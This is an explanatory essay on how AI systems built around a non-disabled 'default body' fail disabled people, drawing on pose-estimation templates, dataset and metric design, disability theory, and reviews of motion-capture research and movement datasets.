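# The default body in AI: how systems modelled on non-disabled people misrepresent and fail disabled people

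## What a default body is and where AI systems contain one

A default body is the body an AI system assumes unless told otherwise. In most systems it is a non-disabled one, with two arms and two legs of matching length, a typical voice and steady hands. Disabled people whose bodies differ from it may get worse results from the system, appear wrongly in its output, or not appear at all.

*InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of a person with a limb deficiency, overlaid with the output of ViTPose, a standard program for tracking bodies. The person has no left wrist, but the program had to put one somewhere and marked it on the torso. The researchers chose the picture to illustrate this failure, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

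ViTPose is a pose estimator, software that finds the positions of a person's joints in an image or video. Developers use such software to analyse sport, build virtual reality and monitor patients in rehabilitation. ViTPose works from a fixed list of labelled points, called keypoints, such as the nose, the left elbow and the left wrist. To train it, developers collect many photographs in which people have marked these points by hand, and adjust the program until its marks are close to the human ones. In a new photograph, many estimators first draw a box round each person and then search the box for the likeliest position of each keypoint. This search always returns a position for every keypoint. The program also gives each position a confidence score, and an app can discard low-scoring points, but a wrist may score low only because the person is holding a hand behind their back.

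### Five points of entry

A body template is a list of body parts or a digital body shape that an AI system applies to everyone. It is the most literal form of the default body, because someone decided in advance which parts a person has. ViTPose, for example, can use the 17 keypoints of COCO, a large public collection of labelled images. These include the left wrist, and every person in an image gets the same 17. Systems that reconstruct the body in three dimensions often fit everyone to SMPL, a digital body with 24 joints.

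A program learns body proportions from its training data. In another picture from Du and colleagues, a person's thighs differ greatly in length, and the program has placed the right knee halfway between hip and ankle, where it could not be. Du and colleagues write that COCO and a second standard collection, MPII, contain only non-disabled people. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, say "predominantly", which is a safer claim about a collection of some 200,000 images. Either way, a program trained on very few images of residual limbs (the part of a limb that remains after amputation, or that a person with a limb difference was born with) has little to learn from about what they look like.

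More photographs would not be enough, because conventional labels have no code for a joint that does not exist. An annotator can mark a keypoint as visible, as hidden but possible to infer, or as uncertain. Yet Qi and colleagues point out that the absence of a joint can be visible. When a photograph clearly shows a residual limb and no prosthesis, anyone can see that there is no wrist. A carbon-fibre running blade similarly has no ankle, so an annotator who must mark one has to pick a spot on the blade, and the program then learns that spot as an ankle. Even with better codes, an annotator may struggle to tell a hidden arm from a missing one in a single still image, so Du and colleagues worked from video.

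The test set, the images on which developers check whether a system works, can also contain a default body. If these images come from the same sources as the training images, a system can fail nearly every amputee and lose almost nothing from its average score. The scoring rule can also hide the failure, since the usual rule for pose estimation does not measure whether a program recognises that a limb is missing. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) describes a similar problem with video captions. Developers grade captions by the share of words that are wrong, but missing punctuation can trouble deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than a misspelt word does. A captioning system's score can therefore improve without its captions becoming easier to follow.

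An interface can be built around a default body even when the model behind it is not. Fingerprint readers may fail for people with a tremor. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human, are often inaccessible to disabled people. Wang and colleagues also quote a user who had to name their disability on an online form. The form had no option for depression or an anxiety disorder, and the user could not continue without falsely declaring that they had no disability.

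Fixing the default body in one of these places can leave it unchanged in the others. If a developer adds a keypoint to the template for the end of a residual limb, the new keypoint does nothing until someone labels it in enough photographs, and nobody will know whether it works until the test set includes people with residual limbs.

### Image generators and CLIP

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from a written instruction, called a prompt. Developers train it on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, and it doesn't need a list of joints. Many generators start from random visual noise and remove it in small steps, each bringing the image closer to fitting the prompt. Others alter an existing photograph according to the prompt, for example by changing a person's pose while keeping the face and background.

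A prompt such as "a woman waiting for a bus" leaves nearly every detail open, so the image generator fills in her age, coat and legs with what was common in training pictures with similar captions. The default body here comes from statistics. Captioning habits probably strengthen it, because people tend to mention a wheelchair but not the absence of one, so the word "woman" on its own ends up attached mostly to pictures of non-disabled women.

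CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image and a text match but does not generate images. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a long list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, adjusting them until an image and its own caption produced similar lists and mismatched pairs produced dissimilar ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space, and a score closer to 1 means a better match.

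Developers build CLIP into other systems, for instance to convert a prompt into numbers that an image generator can use, and researchers use it to grade the resulting pictures. A default body in CLIP can therefore affect both what the generator produces and how the pictures are graded. If few training images captioned "a person" showed anyone with a prosthetic arm, CLIP might score a picture of such a person as a poorer match for "a person", even though the description is accurate. A developer who selects pictures by CLIP score would then tend to discard it.

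### The medical and social models of disability

How we understand disability determines whether the misplaced wrist counts as a problem with the software or with the arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* describes two models that have dominated the debate since the 1970s. In the medical model, the disadvantages disabled people face result mainly from the condition of their bodies or minds. In the social model, those disadvantages result from the relation between disabled people and a society whose buildings, institutions and habits exclude them.

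*Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) contains an influential early statement of the social model. The booklet is about a November 1975 meeting between two British organisations, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) and the Disability Alliance, a federation of groups campaigning mainly about disabled people's incomes. Paul Hunt read out the Union's position, that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The Union distinguished impairment from disability, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. In the Union's terms, an impairment is a feature of the body, such as a missing hand, and disability is what society adds to it through isolation and exclusion. On this view, poverty was a symptom of that exclusion, and a campaign about incomes alone would not remove the cause.

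Some supporters of the social model stress discrimination and compare disabled people to racial minorities. Others stress a mismatch between the range of human bodies and the narrower range that institutions can handle, which can arise without hostility. This second version fits the default body closely, because a list of 17 keypoints excludes amputees whether or not anyone meant it to.

Few people defend the medical model outright, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doctors and philosophers often adopt parts of it without reflection. Critics of the strong social model object that it denies or understates the hardship that impairments such as chronic illness cause by themselves. The model's defenders reply that it does neither, and only reserves the word "disability" for the part that society causes. Neither model settles what to do, since a person can reasonably want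 both a prosthetic hand and software that works when they take it off.

The model of disability that developers hold shapes the AI they build. In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2023) imagine tools that analyse medical records to inform decisions about healthcare and benefits. Developers who hold the medical model would have the tool extract conditions and impairments, while those who hold the social model would have it look in the same records for limits on what a person can do and for barriers in their surroundings. An official would therefore get quite different accounts of the same applicant from the two tools.

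### How many people are disabled

The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Global report on health equity for persons with disabilities*, published in December 2022, estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, had a significant disability in 2021. About 142 million of them had a severe one. The share rises steeply with age, from 5.8% of children under 15 to 34.4% of people over 60, and is higher among women (18%) than men (14.2%). WHO's global estimate is the one usually cited and is still in use. Bajeli-Datt (2026) repeated it in a December 2026 news report, *WHO issues standards for care workers for inclusion of differently abled*.

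WHO's fact sheet *Disability* (2023) defines disability as the result of an interaction between health conditions and a person's circumstances, a compromise between the medical and social models. But WHO's estimate of how many people are disabled counts only health conditions and impairments, because too few countries collect data on the effect of surroundings. WHO acknowledges this and expects the total would be much higher if it could include those effects. National figures vary widely with the method, from 1.5% in Guinea's 2014 census to 32.5% in a Swedish survey of living conditions from 2014 and 2015.

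The 1.3 billion also includes people with depression, hearing loss and many other conditions that a pose estimator would never detect. It is the number of people whom at least one system's default might fail, and any single system will fail far fewer.

### Three kinds of harm

Wang and colleagues reviewed 76 publications on algorithms and disability and sorted the harms they found using a scheme by Shelby and colleagues. Three of its categories matter most here.

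Representational harm is harm done by how a system depicts a group, whether it stereotypes the group, demeans it or leaves it out. A chatbot does this harm when it writes disabled characters as helpless or superhuman and ends their stories happily by removing the disability. Image generators do it when they use a wheelchair as the main sign of disability.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for others. One wheelchair user described a face-login program that recognised their cat but not them. It usually worked after they got out of the wheelchair and onto the floor.

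Allocative harm concerns who gets money, work, housing, education or care. Software that monitors remote exams may flag unusual eye movements as a sign of cheating. A student whose eye condition causes such movements could then be accused and perhaps denied the qualification.

One fault can do more than one kind of harm. The login failure is a nuisance on a home computer, but someone locked out of a computer they need for work could lose their job.

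### General products and systems built for disabled people

Disabled people use general products such as face login, captions and exam software along with everyone else. The default body persists in these products because disabled people are a minority in the data, developers may treat their input as outliers, and an average score barely drops when a system works badly for them.

Even systems built for disabled people often contain a default body, and *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. (The title uses "crip", a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed, as a verb.) Developers often treat disability as a deficit to correct, as when software smooths out stuttered speech. They rely on non-disabled people to define a correct output. For example, sighted people write the image descriptions used to train blind people's tools. And they ask disabled people to supply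 data or comment on a finished product, but seldom to decide what it should do.

A sighted person's description is the right standard when a blind person wants to know exactly what a sighted friend would see in a photograph. It becomes a problem when developers treat it as the only standard and ignore how blind people already make sense of their surroundings by sound, touch and context.

A default can persist even in a product meant for the people it leaves out, such as gloves that translate sign language. The deaf person has to wear the equipment, while the hearing person changes nothing. As Newman-Griffis and colleagues observe, such gloves put the work of communication on the deaf person and keep hearing as the norm.

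## Why default bodies cause harm: the theoretical arguments

Few designers of sign-language gloves probably meant to leave the work of communication to deaf people. Disability scholars attribute such outcomes to a standard of the human body so familiar that people apply it without noticing.

### The normate and the misfit

The literary scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson popularised a name for this standard, the normate, in her book *Extraordinary Bodies* (1997). The word may be older, since a book review in *Breath & Shadow* traces it to Daryl Evans, a president of the Society for Disability Studies, who used it mockingly at a meeting. Reynolds's *The Normate* quotes Garland-Thomson's definition: "the social figure through which people can represent themselves as definitive human beings". People define this figure indirectly, by pointing out whoever differs from it. For example, a news report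 may mention that someone has one hand, but hardly ever that someone has two.

The normate is an ideal rather than an average. The review essay *From Freaks to Goddesses* describes it as white, male and able-bodied, and Garland-Thomson observed that only a minority of people fit the description. A program trained on ordinary photographs will learn what is common, while one trained on advertisements may learn something closer to the normate.

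The philosopher Reynolds defines ableism as the assumption that a typical body is better than an atypical one because it is typical. A list of 17 keypoints only records what most people have, so by that definition it is not ableist in itself. Developers add the judgement that typical is better when they treat the ankle that an annotator had to invent on a running blade as the right answer. *Parental Aesthetic Anxiety, Disability Aesthetics, and the Ethics of Surgical Normalization* argues that surgeons can work towards a similar standard when they operate to bring children's hands closer to a symmetrical, five-fingered norm.

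In a later article, *Misfits* (2011), Garland-Thomson turned from this imagined figure to actual encounters. A misfit, in her sense, is a poor match between a particular body and its surroundings at a particular place and time. The wheelchair user whose computer recognised them only on the floor had the same face when in the wheelchair. Timing can cause a misfit too. Tang and colleagues note that voice assistants may cut off people whose stutter involves many blocks, moments when speech stops. The assistants' waiting time suits fluent speakers.

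A researcher can test for a misfit by changing the waiting time or the camera height and seeing whether the failure disappears. The normate is harder to test because it can explain almost any failure afterwards but does not predict which systems will fail or how often.

### Technoableism

Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology, coined the word technoableism for a faith in technology that treats the elimination of disability as an obvious good. A company can praise its product as empowering while implying that the user's body needs fixing. Newman-Griffis and colleagues make a related criticism of health AI. If developers set out to close the gap between disabled people and "normal" function, their tools will detect impairments and may fail to account for what a person wants to do.

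Tang and colleagues' examples include software that trains autistic people to make eye contact and captioning that deletes stutters by default. They report that many people who stutter would like the option of captions that keep the stutter in. They also suggest workplace software that helps other employees understand autistic colleagues.

Many disabled people want technology that restores a function, and someone who stutters may prefer captions that leave out the stutter in a job interview. Critics of technoableism can accept this, provided the user makes the choice. Their argument is less useful when disabled people want conflicting things. On a video call, a blind person may want to keep their camera off for privacy, while a deaf colleague needs to see faces. Researchers also can't work out from theory how many people would choose to have their stutter captioned.

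### Outliers and averages

Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, imagines people's needs plotted as points in space. Most points would cluster in the middle, and the rest scatter widely around the edge. People in the middle resemble one another, so a program trained on some of them can serve the others. People at the edge differ from those in the middle and from each other. Training a program on typical wheelchair users may therefore do little to help a woman who moves her wheelchair backwards.

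A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a system serves 1,000 people and fails 2% of the time for 990 of them and 40% of the time for the other ten. The overall error rate is (990 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.40) ÷ 1,000, or 2.38%. The table shows how that figure changes when the two rates change.

| Error rate for the 990 | Error rate for the ten | Overall error rate |
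|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 2.38% |
| 2% | 100% | 2.98% |
| 2% | 0% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 40% | 1.39% |

A system that failed all ten people every time would still have an overall error rate below 3%. A developer who wants to lower the average also has little reason to start with the ten. Removing all their errors would lower it by 0.4 percentage points, but so would cutting the majority's error rate from 2% to about 1.6%.

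Reporting results for the ten separately solves only part of the problem. If the system is tried once with each of them and fails four, the observed failure rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples) runs from roughly 17% to 69%. That is enough to show that the ten fare worse than the majority, but not whether the system fails them one time in six or two times in three. With one failure, the interval would run from just under 2% to 40%, and a researcher could not rule out that the system serves them as well as everyone else. If the researcher tested 100 such people and the system failed 40, the interval would narrow to 31% to 50%. But if only one person in a hundred belongs to this group, finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about 10,000 participants.

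In *Outlier bias*, Deitz describes encountering this problem while training models to find kerb ramps in nine urban areas of the United States. The best model was 88% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied with context, partly in ways Deitz could not predict. Splitting the results by city can reveal the predictable differences. The unpredictable ones, which Deitz calls outlier bias, have no obvious group to split by, so Deitz proposes describing individual errors closely, which is slow and subjective.

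### Why group-fairness tests suit disability badly

A group-fairness test compares a system's results, such as the share of applicants it rejects, across groups. The tester has to know who belongs to each group, and the members have to be similar enough for one figure to describe them.

Disabled people vary too much for a single figure to show how well a system works for them. A speech recogniser might work well for wheelchair users and badly for people who stutter, and an error rate for "disabled users" would blend the two. Failures also differ among people who stutter. Tang and colleagues report that those who repeat sounds may see more invented words in their captions, while those with blocks are more likely to be interrupted.

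Disability also changes with the situation. A stutter, for example, varies with the listener, the purpose and the setting, so recordings of people reading aloud in a laboratory may not represent how they speak on the phone. Some people avoid stuttering by switching words, so a listener would hear fluent speech.

Many disabled people do not disclose their disability. Bennett and Keyes (2019) point out in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that they choose strategically whether and how to disclose. If only five of the ten disabled people in the example above disclose, and the system fails two of them, the interval widens to between 12% and 77%, and the other five are counted as non-disabled. People who disclose may also differ from those who do not, for instance because their disability is visible anyway, and a larger sample would not correct for that difference.

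Collecting more information about disability raises privacy objections, but deleting that information does not prevent discrimination, because a program can use details that correlate with disability, such as unusual eye movements. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore distinguishes using such information to discriminate from using it, within limits, to protect people.

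Testers can avoid sorting people into groups by checking whether a system treats similar individuals similarly. But they then need a measure of similarity, which can also be based on a default body. If an employer compares applicants by typing speed, a one-handed programmer will look different from equally good two-handed programmers.

### Whether fairness is the right aim

Bennett and Keyes argue that even if someone solved all these measurement problems, fairness would still be the wrong central goal. They draw on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who objects that fairness work tries to raise a disadvantaged group without asking what more powerful people should give up. She also objects that it tends to consider one identity at a time, although a Black disabled woman may face racism, sexism and ableism together, and that it examines a single setting, such as hiring, although the same norms affect people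 in every setting.

Bennett and Keyes discuss software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and repetitive behaviour. Developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, but doctors are more likely to miss autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, so the data underrepresents them. More varied data would make the software fairer, but Bennett and Keyes argue that it would still strengthen psychiatrists' authority to decide who counts as autistic. They add that it would still assume early diagnosis helps, even though the label can lead to harmful therapies and some people have killed autistic children and called it mercy.

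Their second case is object recognition for blind people. Developers have built such software largely around white, Western, middle-class homes, and it fails to recognise common household objects from elsewhere. More varied data would help, but Bennett and Keyes argue that users would still be leaving part of their judgement to a commercial product they cannot inspect. With a white cane, they make those judgements themselves. Police can also use the same technology for surveillance.

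Bennett and Keyes raise but do not settle the empirical question of whether earlier diagnosis helps or harms autistic children. A family that cannot get support without a diagnosis also has good reason to want an accurate tool, even if the requirement is unjust. Bennett and Keyes themselves call fairness an improvement over doing nothing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that metrics make a discussion of justice more concrete but cannot replace judgement. A fairness test cannot settle whether a hospital should buy diagnostic software, but once the hospital has bought it, only a comparison between groups of children will show which children the software misses.

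### Whose knowledge counts as ground truth

Developers train a program to reproduce answers they treat as correct, known as the ground truth, and then grade it against more of these answers. A mistaken assumption in the answers will therefore not show up as an error.

Under Tang and colleagues' framework for "cripping" AI, developers should expose the assumptions about normal bodies in their work, treat what disabled people know from experience as expertise, and recognise the labour disabled people put into making things accessible. Garland-Thomson also argues, in *Building a World with Disability in It* (2017), that living with a minority body in a world built for the majority can produce distinctive knowledge. She cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and understood the difference between scarlet and crimson by comparing the smells of oranges and grapefruits.

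The clearest figures are for stuttered speech, where annotators who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than 25% of the clips in a widely cited English dataset. A program that agreed with these annotators on every clip would score below 75% against the original labels. Annotators without a stutter tended to follow rigid rules or listen for obvious sounds, while those who stutter also considered breathing, tone and speed.

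Navigation software often treats the widest open space as the best route, but blind people use objects along the way as landmarks, so an empty plaza can be harder for them to cross. Developers of sign language systems have often used hearing interpreters as the model. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreting on television. A system could imitate those interpreters perfectly and most deaf viewers would still not fully understand it.

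Speech therapists themselves disagree about where a stutter begins and ends, so the disagreement over stuttering does not prove that the annotators who stutter were right each time. Users' opinions can also mislead. The deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder warns that deaf people who have put up with poor interpreting all their lives may accept a poor signing avatar as one more style to get used to. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that linguists and interpreters evaluate such systems alongside deaf people. They also acknowledge that none of them is deaf or blind, and that not every disabled person wants to be called "crip".

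### How the definition of disability changes a system

Newman-Griffis and colleagues trace how a definition of disability influences the choice of problem, data and use in AI. They add a relational model to the medical and social models. Under the relational model, disability arises through relationships and is also a political identity. The same person can count as disabled under one model but not another. Someone with chronic pain may have a diagnosis but face few barriers once they have medication and support. Someone with severe arthritis may struggle in every building they enter and still not meet the official criteria for disability.

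The model of disability a team chooses can determine which records it consults, as well as what its tool looks for. For people with spinal cord injuries, the medical model might lead to primary care records, the social model to occupational therapy records, and the relational model to social work records that mention sources of support. Each team depends on what others have recorded. If an agency records the kerb ramps and stairs near people's homes only after they start receiving benefits, it cannot use that information to decide their first applications.

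The intended use determines which mistakes matter. When an official reviews the results, the software should err on the side of including too much, because the official can discard an irrelevant document more easily than notice a missing one. Researchers selecting patients for a study may prefer to miss some people rather than include the wrong ones.

These tools are hypothetical, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues know of no AI system built explicitly on the relational model. Their comparison shows that a definition can change a design, but not how many benefit decisions would change. Finding that out would require running competing tools on the same applications.

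Replacing the medical model of disability with the social model may not remove the default body. *The Ecological-Enactive Model of Disability* (2020) argues that both models describe disabled bodies in terms of impairment, and so compare them with a "normally" embodied person.

### The 2025 review of harms

Wang and colleagues looked for the harms that researchers had already described. In January 2024 they began searching the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for work from 2019 to 2023 that mentioned disability, AI or algorithms, and harm or bias. They limited the search to venues on ethics, accessibility and the way people use computers, and added a few outside journals and reports by non-profits. They found 423 publications and excluded 347, mainly because these mentioned disability only in passing or said little about harm. Of the 76 that remained, 72 came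 from ACM venues. Wang and colleagues identified 175 instances of harm in them, and added three patterns to the scheme by Shelby and colleagues:

- **Inability to verify output.** A blind person often cannot check an automatic image description. Software that explains its answer by highlighting part of the picture assumes a sighted user.
- **Rushed or forced adoption.** An organisation may replace a human interpreter with cheap automatic translation, which satisfies the legal minimum but leaves deaf people worse off.
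- **Legitimising the medical model.** Software designed to detect or eliminate disability can make it seem a scientific fact that disabled people need fixing.

The categories are loose, as Wang and colleagues place the inability to verify output under quality-of-service harm in their introduction and under interpersonal harm in their results.

Wang and colleagues' counts also reflect what researchers have studied. Interpersonal harms, such as loss of privacy or control, were the largest category, with 61 of the 175 instances, while allocative harms made up 10%. The team favoured venues that report users' own experiences, and users notice when a door sensor fails to detect them but may never learn that software rejected their job application. Nearly a third of the publications concerned blind people. Some of the instances were hypothetical, so the review is better evidence of the range of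 possible harms than of their frequency.

### In defence of defaults

A default often makes a system more accurate. To take invented figures, suppose one photographed person in 1,000 has no left wrist, and a program detects this 95% of the time but also wrongly reports the wrist missing for 5% of people who have it. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly report 95 missing wrists and wrongly report 4,995. A program that assumed everyone had a left wrist would make only 100 mistakes. False alarms can outnumber real cases whenever a feature is rare.

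This is a good defence of using a default as a first guess, but it does not justify a default that nobody can change. A rehabilitation app that follows the same patient for months could ask once about their limbs and remember the answer. However, Tang and colleagues warn that personalised systems often make disabled users supply recordings or images, which is work that other users avoid. Personalisation also does not help pedestrians, who have no control over the settings of an approaching car.

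Developers can also object that no system can model everyone. If people at the edge all differ from one another, as Treviranus argues, no list of categories will ever be complete. But a system can still respond cautiously to a person it does not recognise. A car can slow down for something it cannot identify, and exam software can refer an unusual case to a human. Too much caution would make the car useless, and if the exam software refers mostly disabled students, they will face more scrutiny than their classmates. Developers have to measure how often these problems occur before they can choose a sensible threshold for caution.

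The theories lead to different predictions about whether more data would help. If a default body comes from a gap in the training data, adding photographs of wheelchair users should reduce the errors. If Treviranus is right, the program may learn from those photographs what a typical wheelchair user looks like and become more confident when it is wrong about wheelchair users who look different. Only experiments can show which prediction is correct, and the answer may be different for a pose estimator and a self-driving car.

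## Reviews of body templates and movement datasets

Whether more data would help depends partly on what a body template can record. Most body tracking relies on either COCO's 17 keypoints, which describe a body in a flat image, or SMPL, which describes one in three dimensions. Two large reviews of the wider field cover how researchers came to measure moving bodies and whose movements they recorded.

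### COCO's 17 keypoints

The COCO dataset has keypoint labels for about 250,000 people, according to *Simple Multi-Resolution Representation Learning for Human Pose Estimation* (2020). The source code for COCO in OpenMMLab's free pose estimation library lists 17 keypoints: the nose and a left and right eye, ear, shoulder, elbow, wrist, hip, knee and ankle. *OpenPose* (2018) counts five of them as facial points and twelve as body parts. The list has no fingers or toes, so a person who has lost a finger still has all 17 points, while a person whose arm ends above the elbow has 15.

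COCO's labels have no code for a joint that a person does not have. If someone has no left wrist, an annotator can only guess a position or enter 0. The documentation for COCO-WholeBody, an extension of COCO, defines 0 as "not labeled" (*data format*). A wrist outside the frame also gets 0, so anyone who later uses the data cannot tell it from a wrist that does not exist.

Choosing 0 also excludes the wrist from training, so training does not correct the program when it predicts a wrist that does not exist. *AJAHR* (Cho, Choi and Choi, 2025), a paper on reconstructing amputees' bodies in 3D, describes this exclusion as standard practice for both missing and hidden joints.

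The scoring rule has the same gap. *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (Ronchi and Perona, 2017) describes the rule. Each labelled keypoint gets a value of exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*s*²*k*²), where *d* is the distance between the program's mark and the annotator's, *s* is the person's size in the image and *k* is a tolerance for that type of keypoint. A perfect mark gets 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The person's score is the average of these values over the labelled keypoints only.

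If an annotator leaves a missing wrist unlabelled and a program marks the other 16 keypoints perfectly, the score is 1, wherever the program puts the wrist. If the annotator instead guesses a position at the end of the residual limb, and the program puts the wrist far away on the torso, the score is 16/17, or about 0.94. COCO checks each score against ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and this score would fail only the highest.

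Ronchi and Perona also sorted the misplaced keypoints of two leading programs into four types: slight displacement, confusion of left and right, confusion with another person's joint, and marks not near any joint. They identified each type by comparing the program's mark with a labelled position, so a wrist marked on someone without one does not count as an error of any type.

### How SMPL represents a body

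In *SMPL* (2015), Loper, Mahmood and colleagues start from an artist's digital figure, whose surface is a mesh of 6,890 points. Pose parameters bend this figure at the joints, and shape parameters change its build.

The joints form a tree with the pelvis at the root. Every other joint has a parent; the wrist's parent, for example, is the elbow. Three numbers give each joint's rotation relative to its parent, so turning the shoulder moves the whole arm. With 24 joints, including the root, that makes 72 pose parameters.

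To find the shape parameters, the team took thousands of body scans, digitally put them in the same posture and calculated an average body. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the bodies varied. Each shape parameter sets how much of one pattern to add to the average, and programs commonly use ten parameters. SMPL then calculates the joint positions from the resulting surface.

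A program that reconstructs someone from a photograph therefore estimates 82 numbers for the body, none of which sets the number of limbs. Cho and colleagues worked around this by replacing the rotation matrices of a missing joint, and of every joint below it in the tree, with zero matrices, which collapses that part of the surface to a point.

Loper and colleagues modelled how bodies bend using 1,786 scans of 20 women and 20 men. They modelled body shape using scans of 1,700 men and 2,100 women from CAESAR, a US Air Force survey of civilians in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy (Harrison and Robinette, 2002). *1D DATA*, a catalogue of body-measurement surveys, gives the participants' ages as 18 to 65. This range excludes most people over 60, and WHO estimates that about a third of that age group is disabled.

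Including a few amputees would probably have changed little. The team fitted the same mesh to every scan, so a scan of a one-handed person would still have produced a body with two hands, one of them badly distorted. Principal component analysis also favours common variation, so a difference in one body among thousands would hardly affect the first ten patterns.

Loper and colleagues also penalised differences between left and right while learning how bodies bend. Scans do not show the joints, and those along the spine are especially hard to locate. Models trained without the penalty gave reasonable results, but the team found the symmetrical ones more intuitive for animation. The penalty did not apply to the CAESAR scans, so SMPL can represent some asymmetry. Later models in the same family, listed on the team's website, add moving fingers, facial expressions and a more detailed foot, which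 refine parts that the template already gives every body.

### The review of 278 motion-capture papers

Motion capture measures movement with body-worn sensors or with cameras, which often follow markers on the skin. In *The Cadaver in the Machine*, Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024) traced assumptions about bodies in motion capture research through 278 papers from the 1930s onwards. They searched eight academic databases for titles containing words such as "error", "accuracy" and "validity", then followed citations back to earlier work. One member of the team read each paper and noted which errors the researchers had measured, how, and on whom. The team reasoned that the errors researchers choose to measure show what they take for granted about everything else.

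The title refers to cadavers because calculating force depends on measurements taken from them. To work out the load on a runner's knee, a system needs the mass, centre of gravity and resistance to rotation of the thigh and calf, which nobody can measure directly without cutting up a body. Dempster did this with the bodies of eight older white men, for research on cockpit design funded by the US Air Force. Chandler and colleagues dismembered six more male bodies to help design protection against impacts. They chose bodies "in good overall condition", meaning free of congenital anomalies, major surgical alterations, atrophy, excessive wasting and obesity. That definition excluded people born with a limb difference and, in practice, amputees.

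Both studies produced formulas for estimating the same quantities in living people. Other researchers then proposed simpler formulas and treated agreement with Dempster's figures as proof that the new formulas worked. Harvey and colleagues report that Dempster's formulas are still in use, including in systems that many researchers regard as the gold standard. A formula that estimates calf mass from height and weight produces the same estimate for a carbon-fibre prosthesis as for a biological calf.

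Later studies used living participants, but they were not much more varied. In the 1990s, researchers measured how far markers on the skin move independently of the bones beneath in a total of 37 people. Of the 33 whose sex they recorded, 26 were men, and only two of the 37 were noted as overweight. Harvey and colleagues class 30 of the participants as able-bodied. The researchers had recruited the other seven because they already had surgical pins in their bones.

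Validation passes these choices on to new systems. Researchers usually test a new system by checking that it agrees with an accepted one. Harvey and colleagues found this approach in 228 papers, 97% of the validation studies. A system that agrees well enough can then become the standard for the next. In 2005 researchers compared GAITRite, a walkway with pressure sensors, with a Vicon camera system and found strong but imperfect agreement on stride timing. Twelve years later another team tested sensor insoles against GAITRite, which they called a "gold standard". Such comparisons will not reveal a mistake that both systems share. Some developers now use COCO's labels as ground truth in the same way.

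Only 29 studies, or 12%, compared a system's accuracy across groups of people. Eighteen of them compared healthy participants with people who had a particular condition, such as Parkinson's disease or a past hip replacement. Some researchers avoided recruiting patients. Developers of fall detectors often trained and tested them on healthy actors imitating an abnormal walk, although nobody had established that the imitation was close enough.

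The link from Dempster's cadavers to current systems is convincing for estimates of force. It does not explain why ViTPose marked a wrist on a torso, because finding a wrist in a photograph does not involve the mass of an arm, and COCO's list of keypoints has a separate history. Harvey and colleagues also read only peer-reviewed papers in English, so their counts leave out any unpublished tests that companies ran on disabled people.

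### The survey of 704 datasets

*Human Movement Datasets* (Olugbade, Bieńkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 704 open datasets by ten variables, including purpose, sensors, funders and the population groups recorded. Earlier reviews had each covered a single topic, so the team, whose fields included clinical psychology, machine learning and music cognition, searched systematically across disciplines. They also assessed the datasets for human diversity and for ecological validity, meaning how closely a recording resembles movement in ordinary life.

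*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the 704 datasets in the review included disabled people playing sport, expressing themselves artistically or doing everyday tasks. Later researchers quote this finding more often than any other from the review.

Some movement datasets do include disabled people. *A Review of Computational Approaches for Evaluation of Rehabilitation Exercises* (2020) describes KIMORE, a public collection of exercise recordings from 44 healthy people and 34 patients with chronic motor disabilities. Disabled people appear in such data as patients doing prescribed exercises, so a program whose only data on disabled people came from KIMORE would have no examples of them cooking or playing basketball.

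Even rehabilitation datasets often use healthy people in place of patients. *A Medical Low-Back Pain Physical Rehabilitation Dataset for Human Body Movement Analysis* (2024) lists several examples, including UI-PRMD, in which ten healthy people perform physical therapy exercises. Its labels record only whether an exercise was correct. A program trained on these recordings could classify a patient with a stiff shoulder as doing an exercise wrong, even if they did it as well as their body allowed.

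Movement datasets have a similar gap for older adults. *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (2025) found that general-purpose datasets of walking and other movement often omit participants' ages, and that the ones giving ages include no older adults. Four datasets contain movements labelled "old" in style, but nothing indicates that these represent anyone other than healthy older people.

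The survey's finding should be cited with a date, because the journal accepted the paper in May 2022 and it covers only datasets available up to about then. Researchers have since released synthetic images of wheelchair users, in WheelPose, and of amputees, in AJAHR, though these show figures made to resemble disabled people. Other researchers have recorded real disabled people. Du and colleagues worked with videos of people with limb deficiencies in 2026, and Morgan, Tonkin and colleagues, in *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson’s disease*, recorded people with and without the disease in a home-like setting. Given these recordings, the finding no longer safely describes the field, but Cho and colleagues still repeated it without a date in 2025.

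### Why disabled people are missing from the data

Huang and colleagues point out that disabled people may have more trouble travelling to a laboratory and communicating with researchers during recruitment. In the laboratory, a wheelchair user may not be able to move easily among the frames and cameras of a motion-capture rig. Some of the required poses may also be difficult or dangerous for someone with a motor impairment, even if a non-disabled volunteer can hold them easily.

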